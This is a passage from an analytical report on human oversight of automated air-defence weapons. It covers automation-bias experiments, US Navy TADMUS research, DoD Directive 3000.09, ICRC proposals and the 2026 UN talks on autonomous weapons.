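| Right first answers abandoned for wrong advice | 10% | 35% |
| Wrong first answers kept despite right advice | 51% | 80% |
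| Wrong final answers after wrong advice | 31% | 66% |

On these estimates, the cadets were better than the public at both using good advice and resisting bad advice. The last row matters most for a weapon, because a supervisor who makes the same mistake as the machine can approve a wrongful engagement without any automation bias. The cadets would have let through nearly a third of the algorithm's errors on the easier pictures. The public would have let through about two-thirds, or just over half if 65% of their first answers had been right.

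The researchers' description of the adviser also influenced the cadets. In a separate comparison, they switched after 8.5% of the advice from well-tested sources and 4.6% of the advice from sources still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the descriptions were unrelated to accuracy, and the cadets had no way to know that. Soldiers who base their trust on what their superiors tell them will be well calibrated only if that information is accurate. The Army, for example, had told Patriot crews to trust a system that its testers knew could mistake aircraft for missiles.

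People can also defer to a machine when the target is a person. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy fighters from civilians with advice from a robot. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

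### Does less time mean more trust in the machine?

Neither aircraft experiment shows how time pressure alone affects the way people check a machine's identification. Both varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft was covered, so the two effects cannot be separated. The limit also applied to the first identification, which participants made before they saw any advice. Two experiments on civilian tasks varied only the time.

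In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), people compared faces with help from a simulated facial recognition system. Under the greatest time pressure, they followed the system more often, and its help improved their accuracy most. They did not accept significantly more of its errors, but the system made so few errors that the experiment could easily have missed an increase. At every level of time pressure, people using the system were less accurate than the system alone.

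That last result complicates the argument that human approval improves accuracy. A person who overrules a good classifier will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, so approval reduces total errors only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. It can still be worthwhile if the mistakes people catch are the worst ones, such as firing on an airliner.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that an automated aid slightly lowered screeners' accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%. Screeners with more time were right in 90.4% of cases, and those with less time in 83.7%. Time pressure increased missed forbidden items more than it increased false alarms. A hurried air-defence crew might likewise let an attack through, but its orders could make it more likely to fire. An Iron Dome commander whose superiors treat anything launched towards Israel as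 a threat will probably fire when in doubt.

Published experiments that change only the time available to a weapon's supervisor are hard to find. The decision-window formula gives the number of seconds a supervisor has, but no measured curve relates those seconds to the share of errors the supervisor catches. Such a curve would help a navy decide, for example, whether extending a window from 7 seconds to 34 is worth the cost of a better radar.

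### Approval, veto and the sense of responsibility

There is little direct evidence on approval and veto either. Human-factors researchers call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". *Effect of pilot and air traffic control experiences* (2013) compared the two in a drone simulator, using pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither. It tested who could safely operate drones in civil airspace, so participants did not judge targets.

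Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, argue for requiring the operator's approval because it keeps the operator engaged, which limits automation bias. They make an exception when almost no time remains. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it. The exception covers the fast missile attacks for which armed forces most want a veto arrangement. For slower targets such as propeller drones, their advice would favour approval until there are too many targets to approve in the time available.

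In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested something close to approval under a strict deadline. Each of 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights shown on video. When something went wrong, such as bad weather, an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

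For some overseers, a simulated AI system left only four, two or one of the actions available, but it never blocked the right one. The last flight ended in a crash whatever the overseer chose, so that everyone experienced a failure.

Overseers with a single permitted action decided faster and more accurately than the others, and felt less responsible for the crash. The effect on responsibility was large, with the number of options accounting for roughly 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers. These overseers also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. Two options were enough to remove most of the effect on responsibility. People with two, four or six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt or how accurately they decided.

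An overseer with one permitted action is in much the same position as an operator who can only approve or refuse a computer's firing plan. These overseers were more accurate because the AI system was always right until the last flight, when refusing would not have helped, so the study cannot show whether people in this position would catch a bad plan. The overseers rejected the proposed action in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

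Their weaker sense of responsibility was reasonable, because they had less influence over the outcome. Faas and colleagues see a dilemma, since restricting the overseer makes the operation safer but undermines one of the main reasons for having an overseer, which is that somebody should be answerable. They warn against turning the overseer into a scapegoat and against pseudo-choices, which are extra options that make people feel responsible without giving them real control. A weapon's supervisor would need an alternative that could change the result, such as holding fire while an interceptor follows the target and sends back a picture.

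The participants answered questions about a crash that harmed nobody, and most presumably had little experience with drones. The study also did not measure whether people who felt less responsible paid less attention. If they did, a crew that only approves plans would get worse at catching errors over time.

### What the US Navy learned from its own officers

After the attack on USS Stark and the shootdown of Iran Air 655, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), in which experienced officers took part.

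*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains why even experts find air threats hard to judge. An officer with complete information would use about twelve variables, and two or three are seldom enough to judge a threat. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more threatening, but many aircraft fly in between. Iran Air 655 was between those altitudes shortly before the Vincennes fired, but the ship's crew believed it was in the threatening range.

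*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the errors that experienced teams made in simulators. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept to their first assessment after new information contradicted it. These errors closely resemble those that investigators and later analysts suspected aboard Vincennes. The similarity does not prove what happened on the ship, but it suggests that an ordinary crew could have made the same mistakes.

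An earlier analysis had found that officers assessed a situation mostly by matching it to something they had seen before. This accounted for 87% of their exchanges of information, and building a new explanation to fit odd facts accounted for another 12%. They chose tactics in much the same way, by recognising which one the rules of engagement called for. The designers therefore built displays to support recognition and deliberately left the decisions to the officers.

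The redesigned screens included these features:

- an arrow beside each track, showing whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending
- a side view of the aircraft's height and distance over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's
- a chart of the planned responses, showing when each was due and which the crew had already carried out
- a panel listing the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions behind it

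The arrow and the side view would have addressed the confusion over altitude aboard Vincennes. On older systems, officers had to work out whether an aircraft was climbing, often from numbers they had to remember.

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the displays with eight expert teams, concentrating on the commanding officer and the officer who directs the ship's weapons. Each team ran two simulated peacekeeping missions with the new displays and two without, all with many ambiguous contacts in a short time. With the displays, the teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through a mission, but not late, when those contacts may have become obvious. They also took significantly more of the required defensive actions against imminent threats and spent less time passing sensor data to one another by voice.

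The test did not count how often the teams would have fired at a neutral or friendly aircraft. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such mistakes, but that is only their opinion. A display that made teams quicker to act against every contact would also have increased defensive actions. The number of radio warnings and radar illuminations did not change, which is some evidence that the displays had not simply made the teams more aggressive. Eight teams are too few to reveal much about rare mistakes.

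The programme developed training alongside the displays, and each improved performance in separate tests. Johnston, Paris and Smith (1999), in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, describe a plan to test them together with experienced officers, when only four teams had finished. Instructors could pause a replay at a difficult moment and have the team plan its response. One such moment arose because the rules of engagement required a crew to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, and in the Persian Gulf the aircraft could be close enough to attack before it left. A team that plans its response in advance has less to decide in the few seconds of an engagement.

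### How far the results apply to real crews

Trained crews would probably perform better than the ordinary volunteers did. Many of the volunteers could barely identify the aircraft, and the cadets did much better even though they had less training than a crew.

Other features of the aircraft experiments probably make people look better at supervision than they would be at a console. Participants formed their own view before they saw any advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's label from the start and may never form an independent opinion. In the easier rounds, cadets could also catch the algorithm's mistakes by looking closely at details in the picture, such as a wing tip. An operator who studies a mislabelled radar track may learn nothing new, because the display can repeat the faulty data that misled the system, as it did near Zikim and Tehran.

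The experimental adviser was also wrong half the time, unlike a working air-defence system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Hawley's field research on Patriot crews is consistent with this finding.

Rare errors are hard to study because they take many trials to observe. The cadets faced about 258 wrong identifications from the algorithm on the easier pictures. If the algorithm had been wrong once in 1,000 rounds, each of the 236 cadets would have needed about 1,100 easier rounds with its advice for the group to face as many errors. They had about two each, in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes.

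The aircraft experiments also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Every round put an aircraft on the screen, so the experiments could not reproduce an evening like the one aboard Stark, when the crew expected no attack.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. The volunteer experiments mainly concern users. A person alone with a survey has no superior who expects a shot, and no colleague who might speak up or stay silent, as people on Gettysburg and the carrier did. TADMUS came closer to real conditions because it used teams and realistic displays, but it did not measure wrongful engagements. A military could fill much of this gap by inserting a few false identifications into long simulator shifts, without telling the crews when, and counting how many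 they catch when given different amounts of time to decide.

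## Rules for supervised defensive weapons

Rule-makers have no measure of how many errors a supervisor catches in a given number of seconds, so they mostly limit what the weapon may attack and where, and expect less of the supervisor when time is short. The general law of war and the older treaties on mines apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with these weapons specifically. The main texts that do are a US Defense Department directive, which binds only American forces, a set of proposals from the Red Cross, and a United Nations text that is not binding.

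### The American exemption

The Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before development starts, and officials at the same level must approve it again before units receive it.

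The 2023 version exempts operator-supervised weapons from this senior review if they select and engage "materiel targets" in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". They must also protect either a fixed installation with people in it or the crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft that carries them. A time-critical attack arrives too fast for deliberation, and a saturation attack involves too many threats for a crew to consider each one. Phalanx on a warship fits the exemption almost exactly.

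The word "materiel" restricts the exemption to objects. The 2012 version was plainer, allowing such weapons to choose targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Neither version prohibits weapons that target people, but both require senior review, which the deputy secretary of defense can waive in cases of urgent military need. The US Army would need the senior officials' approval for a sentry gun that fired at intruders by itself, but not for one that could fire only after an operator unlocked it.

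The restriction also does little to protect people inside an object, such as the pilot of an F/A-18, because the aircraft counts as materiel. Patriot crews limited to engaging missiles, a stricter rule than the directive's, still shot down two jets in 2003. Patriot's long range may not count as local defence, but the exemption would still cover a ship's gun that mistook a jet for a missile.

The directive also defines supervision modestly. Operators must be able to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This means they must be able to stop a faulty weapon from continuing to fire, but not necessarily prevent the first wrongful shot. A person with a few seconds can often do that. The standard is realistic for Phalanx, although the first aircraft fired on by mistake could still be hit.

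Exempt weapons must still pass legal review and realistic testing, and trained operators must be able to understand their controls. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator. These requirements are sensible, but testing helps only if someone acts on the results, and the Army did not act on Patriot's.

The 2023 revision also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This exemption is harder to justify because when an attack threatens no one, as with the uncrewed submarine discussed earlier, a crew should fire only if certain that no innocent person is aboard the target. The exemption would be acceptable if it covered only missiles and drones, but it covers "materiel", which includes crewed aircraft.

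### What the Red Cross would allow

The ICRC has called for a binding treaty since 2021, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) sets out the legal reasoning. The paper's definition of an autonomous weapon covers mines, close-in guns such as Phalanx, and the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles fired at a vehicle. It excludes missiles that only lock on to a target someone has already chosen. It also excludes Iron Dome as its crews describe it, because a person releases each interceptor.

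The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose workings and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. According to the paper, this would probably cover many weapons that rely on machine learning, and some swarms. The second is any weapon that targets people directly. A sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier who bends to lay down a rifle from one who bends to pick it up, and the law protects only the one who is surrendering.

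Most states have banned anti-personnel mines but still allow anti-vehicle mines, which is a precedent for treating people and objects differently. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them on the battlefield, and the ICRC thinks a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would also work best if adopted before armies build them.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC proposes a combination of limits:

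- They may attack only military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.
- They may operate only for a limited time, over a limited area, and for a limited number of engagements.
- They may operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A person must, as far as feasible, supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off. Otherwise they must destroy or disable themselves.

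The phrase "by nature" excludes objects that are lawful targets only temporarily. A civilian bus that carries soldiers to the front is a military objective during the trip, and a civilian object again when it returns to its usual route. A weapon activated during the trip might strike the bus after the trip ends. A missile's status doesn't change like this, so the limit barely restricts missile defence.

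The limit on duration follows from how the ICRC counts attacks. It treats every strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Whoever switches the weapon on must therefore be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, for the whole time it is active. The earlier formula for wrongful engagements can turn this into a number of hours. If r harmless aircraft enter the weapon's reach each hour, p is the chance that it fires on any one of them, and a is the expected number of wrongful engagements the commander will accept, the weapon may stay in automatic mode for

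T = a / (r × p)

hours. With two aircraft an hour, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a limit of 0.01, this gives five hours. With 20 aircraft an hour it gives 30 minutes. The figures are illustrative, and the law does not fix a value for a, but a commander who can't estimate r and p has no basis for saying how long is too long.

The paper also considers weapons that fire too fast for anyone to intervene. The law may require a commander to choose a slower weapon or method if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm by allowing a person to intervene. There may be no such alternative against a missile flying at 900 m/s. There usually is one against a single Shahed, which left a window of more than five minutes in the earlier example, so a commander who leaves a weapon in automatic mode against drones needs a reason other than lack of time, such as the number of drones.

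### How Phalanx and Iron Dome would fare

The table applies the ICRC's tests to Phalanx in automatic mode at sea and to a hypothetical Iron Dome that fires without approval. If the real Iron Dome cannot fire without approval, the proposed limits would not apply to it.

| ICRC test | Phalanx on a ship | Iron Dome without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable and predictable | Largely, since it looks for speed and heading, though chaff may have misled it in 1991 | Largely, since rockets follow a calculable path, though machine-gun fire misled it in 2018 |
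| Does not target people | Passes | Passes |
| Only military objectives by nature | Passes against missiles | Passes against rockets and shells |
| Limited time and area | Reaches 5 km at most, and the captain decides for how long | Guards a whole town, often for months |
| Limited number of engagements | About 21 seconds of fire before it is empty | Up to 60 or 80 interceptors |
| No civilians present | Usually passes in the open sea, fails in a busy strait | Fails |
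| Supervisor can stop it | 14 to 48 seconds to veto | Seconds |

Iron Dome fails the test on civilians because it is used near the people it protects, and the Army's land-based Phalanx would fail too. The test makes sense for a weapon that attacks vehicles, since civilians nearby may drive something similar or stand too close. It suits missile defence poorly, because the people at risk are those in aircraft and those underneath the debris. A rule could protect them better by requiring the battery to keep clear of air routes and, where it can, to intercept away from homes. The ICRC might answer that a person can keep approving each launch, as Israel's crews do, but that would stop working if a barrage left only two seconds for each approval.

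An automatic weapon could pass both tests, including the one on people, and still kill the two people in a friendly jet or the crew of a neutral warship. The ICRC lists fighter jets and warships as military objectives by nature, and both have crews.

### What the UN text says

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block them. In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. According to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a revised draft on 3 September 2026, and the group adopted its report the next day.

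The text changed a good deal in its last nine months. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, was stricter in several places than the text that followed.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Limit the types of target, and use the weapons only against "military objects" | The July 2026 draft had no such restriction and no ban on targeting people |
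| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Predictability | Users must be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects | The July draft also asked for reliable, traceable and explainable functions, and the final report removed those terms |
| Automation bias | States should prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible" | Not among the deletions that campaigners listed |
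| Applicable law | International law, "in particular" the law of war | The law of war only |

ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July changes. It urges the group to restore the limit to military objectives by nature and proposes a ban on weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the September deletions and names Russia and the United States among the governments that insisted on changes. The group also cut the references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. The loss of the reference to design matters for supervision because designers decide whether the operator's screen shows altitude and whether a weapon has a mode between full automation and none.

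The December draft asked states to make sure that people could deactivate a weapon in time, or that the weapon would destroy or disable itself. It also called for understandable displays, training in what a weapon can and cannot do, and investigations of incidents that may have broken the law. It set no minimum time for a supervisor to intervene and did not require approval of each shot.

The clause on automation bias is the weakest of these. It uses "should", and an army could comply by adding an hour to a training course, without testing whether its crews catch errors. A stronger clause, which would be easy to write, would require armies to plant false identifications in simulator shifts and record the share that crews reject.

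The group's definition matters more for existing defences. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explained that it depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had declined proposals to define these weapons by purpose or primary function. A defensive purpose therefore does not exempt a system. Phalanx is covered because it can fire by itself, and apparently remains covered even while its crew keep it in manual mode. Iron Dome is covered if it has an automatic mode that the army has not disclosed. The text leaves room to exclude certain systems later.

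The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets. People planning an attack determine the targets themselves if they pick out a particular formation, but if they only name a category and the machine finds members of it, the weapon is still autonomous. Lt. Kisilov seems to have approved a specific group over Eilat, since his approval covered four rockets he had looked at. A Phalanx captain who turns on automatic mode has named only a category.

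Governments accepted this text but read it differently. Turkey stated on record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard, and that weapons may act within limits a person has already authorised, including to protect themselves. The United States had already rejected the phrase "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose its form, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory talks. An operator with five seconds and an order to fire at everything could satisfy any of these three readings.

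### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

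The compromise, reached early on 21 November, gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, saying the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. Austria had warned in September that another mandate to discuss the subject would settle nothing. The new mandate goes further by asking for an instrument, but any government that opposed a treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

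No international rule currently specifies when a navy may leave a gun in automatic mode. The general law of war and national policies like the American directive govern that decision.

### Whether existing defences keep a person in control

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots tentatively accepts Phalanx and Iron Dome because of their targets, their surroundings and the operator's power to override them.

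The override is the weakest of these reasons. The false launch near Zikim showed that it is of little use when the operator has only five seconds. Sailors with 14 seconds can veto a Phalanx burst, but only if they already have a reason to. The Zikim launches killed no one because the interceptors were fired at bullets in airspace without airliners. The Campaign's verdict on these two weapons is therefore defensible, mainly because of what they shoot at and where.

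Even those grounds are too loose. In 2003, Patriot would have met a rule that required only that a weapon target missiles. A better rule would depend on how often the weapon's sensors confuse missiles with crewed aircraft and how many crewed aircraft will be in range. Phalanx has few crewed aircraft in range on the open sea, and Iron Dome rarely confuses them with missiles. Patriot did badly on both measures in Iraq.

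Bode and Watts dispute that strict limits on air-defence weapons amount to meaningful human control. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that human control over such weapons is meaningless because the task is too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate, and that it has lost meaning over time as more tasks were automated with each generation.

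The case for the first sense is strong wherever the window is a few seconds, and Patriot's history supports the second. But a gunner of the 1960s, who took part in every step, still had no time to deliberate about a fast missile and would usually have missed it. Some of the control that automation removed was therefore control over a defence that didn't work. Because Bode and Watts chose their four systems because the systems had failed, the study can show how supervision breaks down but not how often.

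They worry most about precedent. They argue that practice has made a token human role look normal, and that this unspoken norm undercuts the talks in Geneva. However, the American directive has set out the norm openly since 2012. Their fear that it would spread has some support, because the directive's 2012 exemption covered weapons that defended people and the 2023 version added weapons that defend machines. But the expert group refused to define autonomous weapons by purpose, a definition that would have exempted air defence in general.

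They propose writing their three conditions for meaningful control into law as limits on what armies may build. An operator can learn how the system works in training, and a crew can understand most of the situation before the alarm. Only questioning the machine's choice has to happen in the seconds after the track appears. If the law required this in every engagement, a ship could not use automatic mode against a 900 m/s missile, and a crew that obeyed could die as the Stark's sailors did.

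A more workable rule would require the operator to question the machine's choice whenever the decision window is long enough. The Patriot crew that killed the Tornado's airmen had about a minute, and crews facing a lone propeller drone have several minutes. In those cases a commander could not blame a lack of time for skipping the check. Bode and Watts themselves accept that control over specific targeting decisions will have limits that training will not remove.

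### Moving the decision to the commander

Other writers accept that an operator can do little in seconds and want human judgement exercised earlier. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Before the weapon went into action, commanders would deliberate and record what it may do and in which circumstances, and they would be accountable for the result.

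Governments have moved some way towards this idea. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the expert group asked in 2025 whether people could exercise judgement indirectly, before a system selects its target. Israel later argued for dropping a reference to the moment of engagement. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that once people have determined the specific targets, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made". That argument is persuasive for a guided missile sent at a chosen radar site, but it does not cover a weapon that a crew has switched on to wait for whatever arrives.

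Sari offers the main legal objection. The duty to verify a target has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the individual object. Because the duty concerns the actual object the weapon selects, nobody can fully meet it when switching the weapon on. With Phalanx, for example, a captain can decide in advance that an object diving at the ship at missile speed is a lawful target, and can find out how reliable the radar is. But only the machine, or a very quick supervisor, can establish that an approaching object fits that description.

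The ICRC similarly holds that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own, because attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be wrong. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances. A commander with seven seconds may be able to do almost nothing, so nearly all the precautions have to be taken in the earlier decision. A commander who has five minutes but relies only on the earlier decision has skipped a check that was possible.

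Decisions made in advance also go out of date. On the night the USS Gettysburg fired at friendly jets, commanders changed the plan after the aircraft had taken off. A directive written that afternoon would probably have assumed that the ship's identification system worked.

An advance order for an automatic weapon would therefore have to state that it lapses after a set number of hours or shots, when identification equipment fails, or when friendly aircraft take off. The shot limit is useful because errors repeat. A weapon that had to stop after two launches at the same kind of target, until someone released it again, could still hit one friendly jet but would be less likely to hit a second. The pause could be fatal during a real salvo, so a commander would need to lift the limit for threats that nothing harmless resembles, such as a ballistic warhead confirmed by an independent sensor.

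Under orders of this sort, the supervisor would only have to check whether one of a few listed exceptions applies, such as a towing aircraft still within the gun's reach. A trained person can do that in a few seconds, which is too little time for anyone to identify an unknown track from scratch.
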